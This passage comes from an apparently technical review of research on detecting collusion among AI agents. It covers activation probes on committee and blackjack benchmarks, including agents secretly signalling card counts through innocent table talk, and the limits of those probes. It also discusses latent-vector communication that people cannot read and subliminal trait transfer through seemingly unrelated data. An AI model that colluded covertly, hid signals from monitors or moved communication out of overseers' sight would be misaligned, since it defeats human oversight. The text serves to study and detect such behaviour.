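Collusion is harder to study by opening one agent, since it involves at least two. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark in which four agents sit on a committee and two of them secretly agree to push through a bad option. A linear probe gives each agent a score for how much its activations resemble a colluder's. One of their methods then sorts the scores from highest to lowest and computes

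$$S = \frac{s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}}{2}$$

which is large when two agents stand out from the others. They trained the probes on committees and tested them on blackjack games, in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to another through innocent-looking table talk. In each of four open models, the best method ranked colluding groups above honest ones at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with a few examples to guide it, caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. However, no single method was best across all tasks, so an inspector who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

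These probes may detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. In the benchmark, every colluder had received this instruction and no honest agent had. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instruction and refused. With Qwen3-14B, a probe trained in the original way scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers (0.5 is chance). Their best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing. A classifier given only surface details, such as message length and speaking order, scored 0.88 at telling colluders from ordinary honest agents.

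Mohsin and Rahman still found some sign of the decision to collude. They gave agents identical prompts, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. With the instruction removed, the probe scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers. When they allowed false alarms in 1% of honest groups, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts. In another experiment, they erased their best probe's direction from colluders' activations, and the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction didn't lower the share. Colluders therefore seem to use whatever this direction represents, but adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude.

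Both studies score each agent separately and then combine the scores, so they don't show that one agent's activations affected another's. Rose and colleagues first defined collusion causally, requiring that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without some communication. They replaced this with a weaker definition based on correlation because researchers can't always rerun the agents. They could rerun them in their own committee scenarios, and they plan to.

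*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) measures the mutual information between agents' hidden states, draws a graph of the dependencies and uses it to split the agents into two groups. The method recovered known groupings among small agents trained by reinforcement learning and in experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, and it followed agents when they changed groups. But two agents that read the same file would have related activations even if they never communicated. The paper calls for stronger causal controls and larger tests.

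### Influence that readers of messages can miss

Some agents exchange internal states instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes ordinary messages as a "language bottleneck", because the sender has to turn its internal state into tokens and the receiver has to turn them back into vectors. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) passes activations from one model to another to save compute and improve performance. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender collects its last hidden states while it generates a message. A small trained network adapts these states, and the receiver takes them as input in place of token embeddings.

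Models that exchange vectors instead of text could be easier to trace. Vectors are continuous, so gradients can pass from the receiver back into the sender, although they would still stop at any tokens the sender had sampled. But people cannot read the vectors, so they would depend on interpretability tools to learn what they can now read in a transcript.

Even readable text can carry information that a reader would miss. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between related models through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model receives a prompt that gives it a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes picks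 up the obsession, even beginning an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Other researchers found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

The effect may be less general than it first seemed. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added parameters. The effect also requires training, and an agent that only reads a message doesn't change its parameters, so the risk is clearest for agents that learn from one another's output. If A's trait reached C in this way, reading the messages might reveal nothing, and patching A during a later conversation would come too late. Researchers would have to trace the influence through the changes training made to C's parameters, but an attribution graph treats those parameters as fixed.
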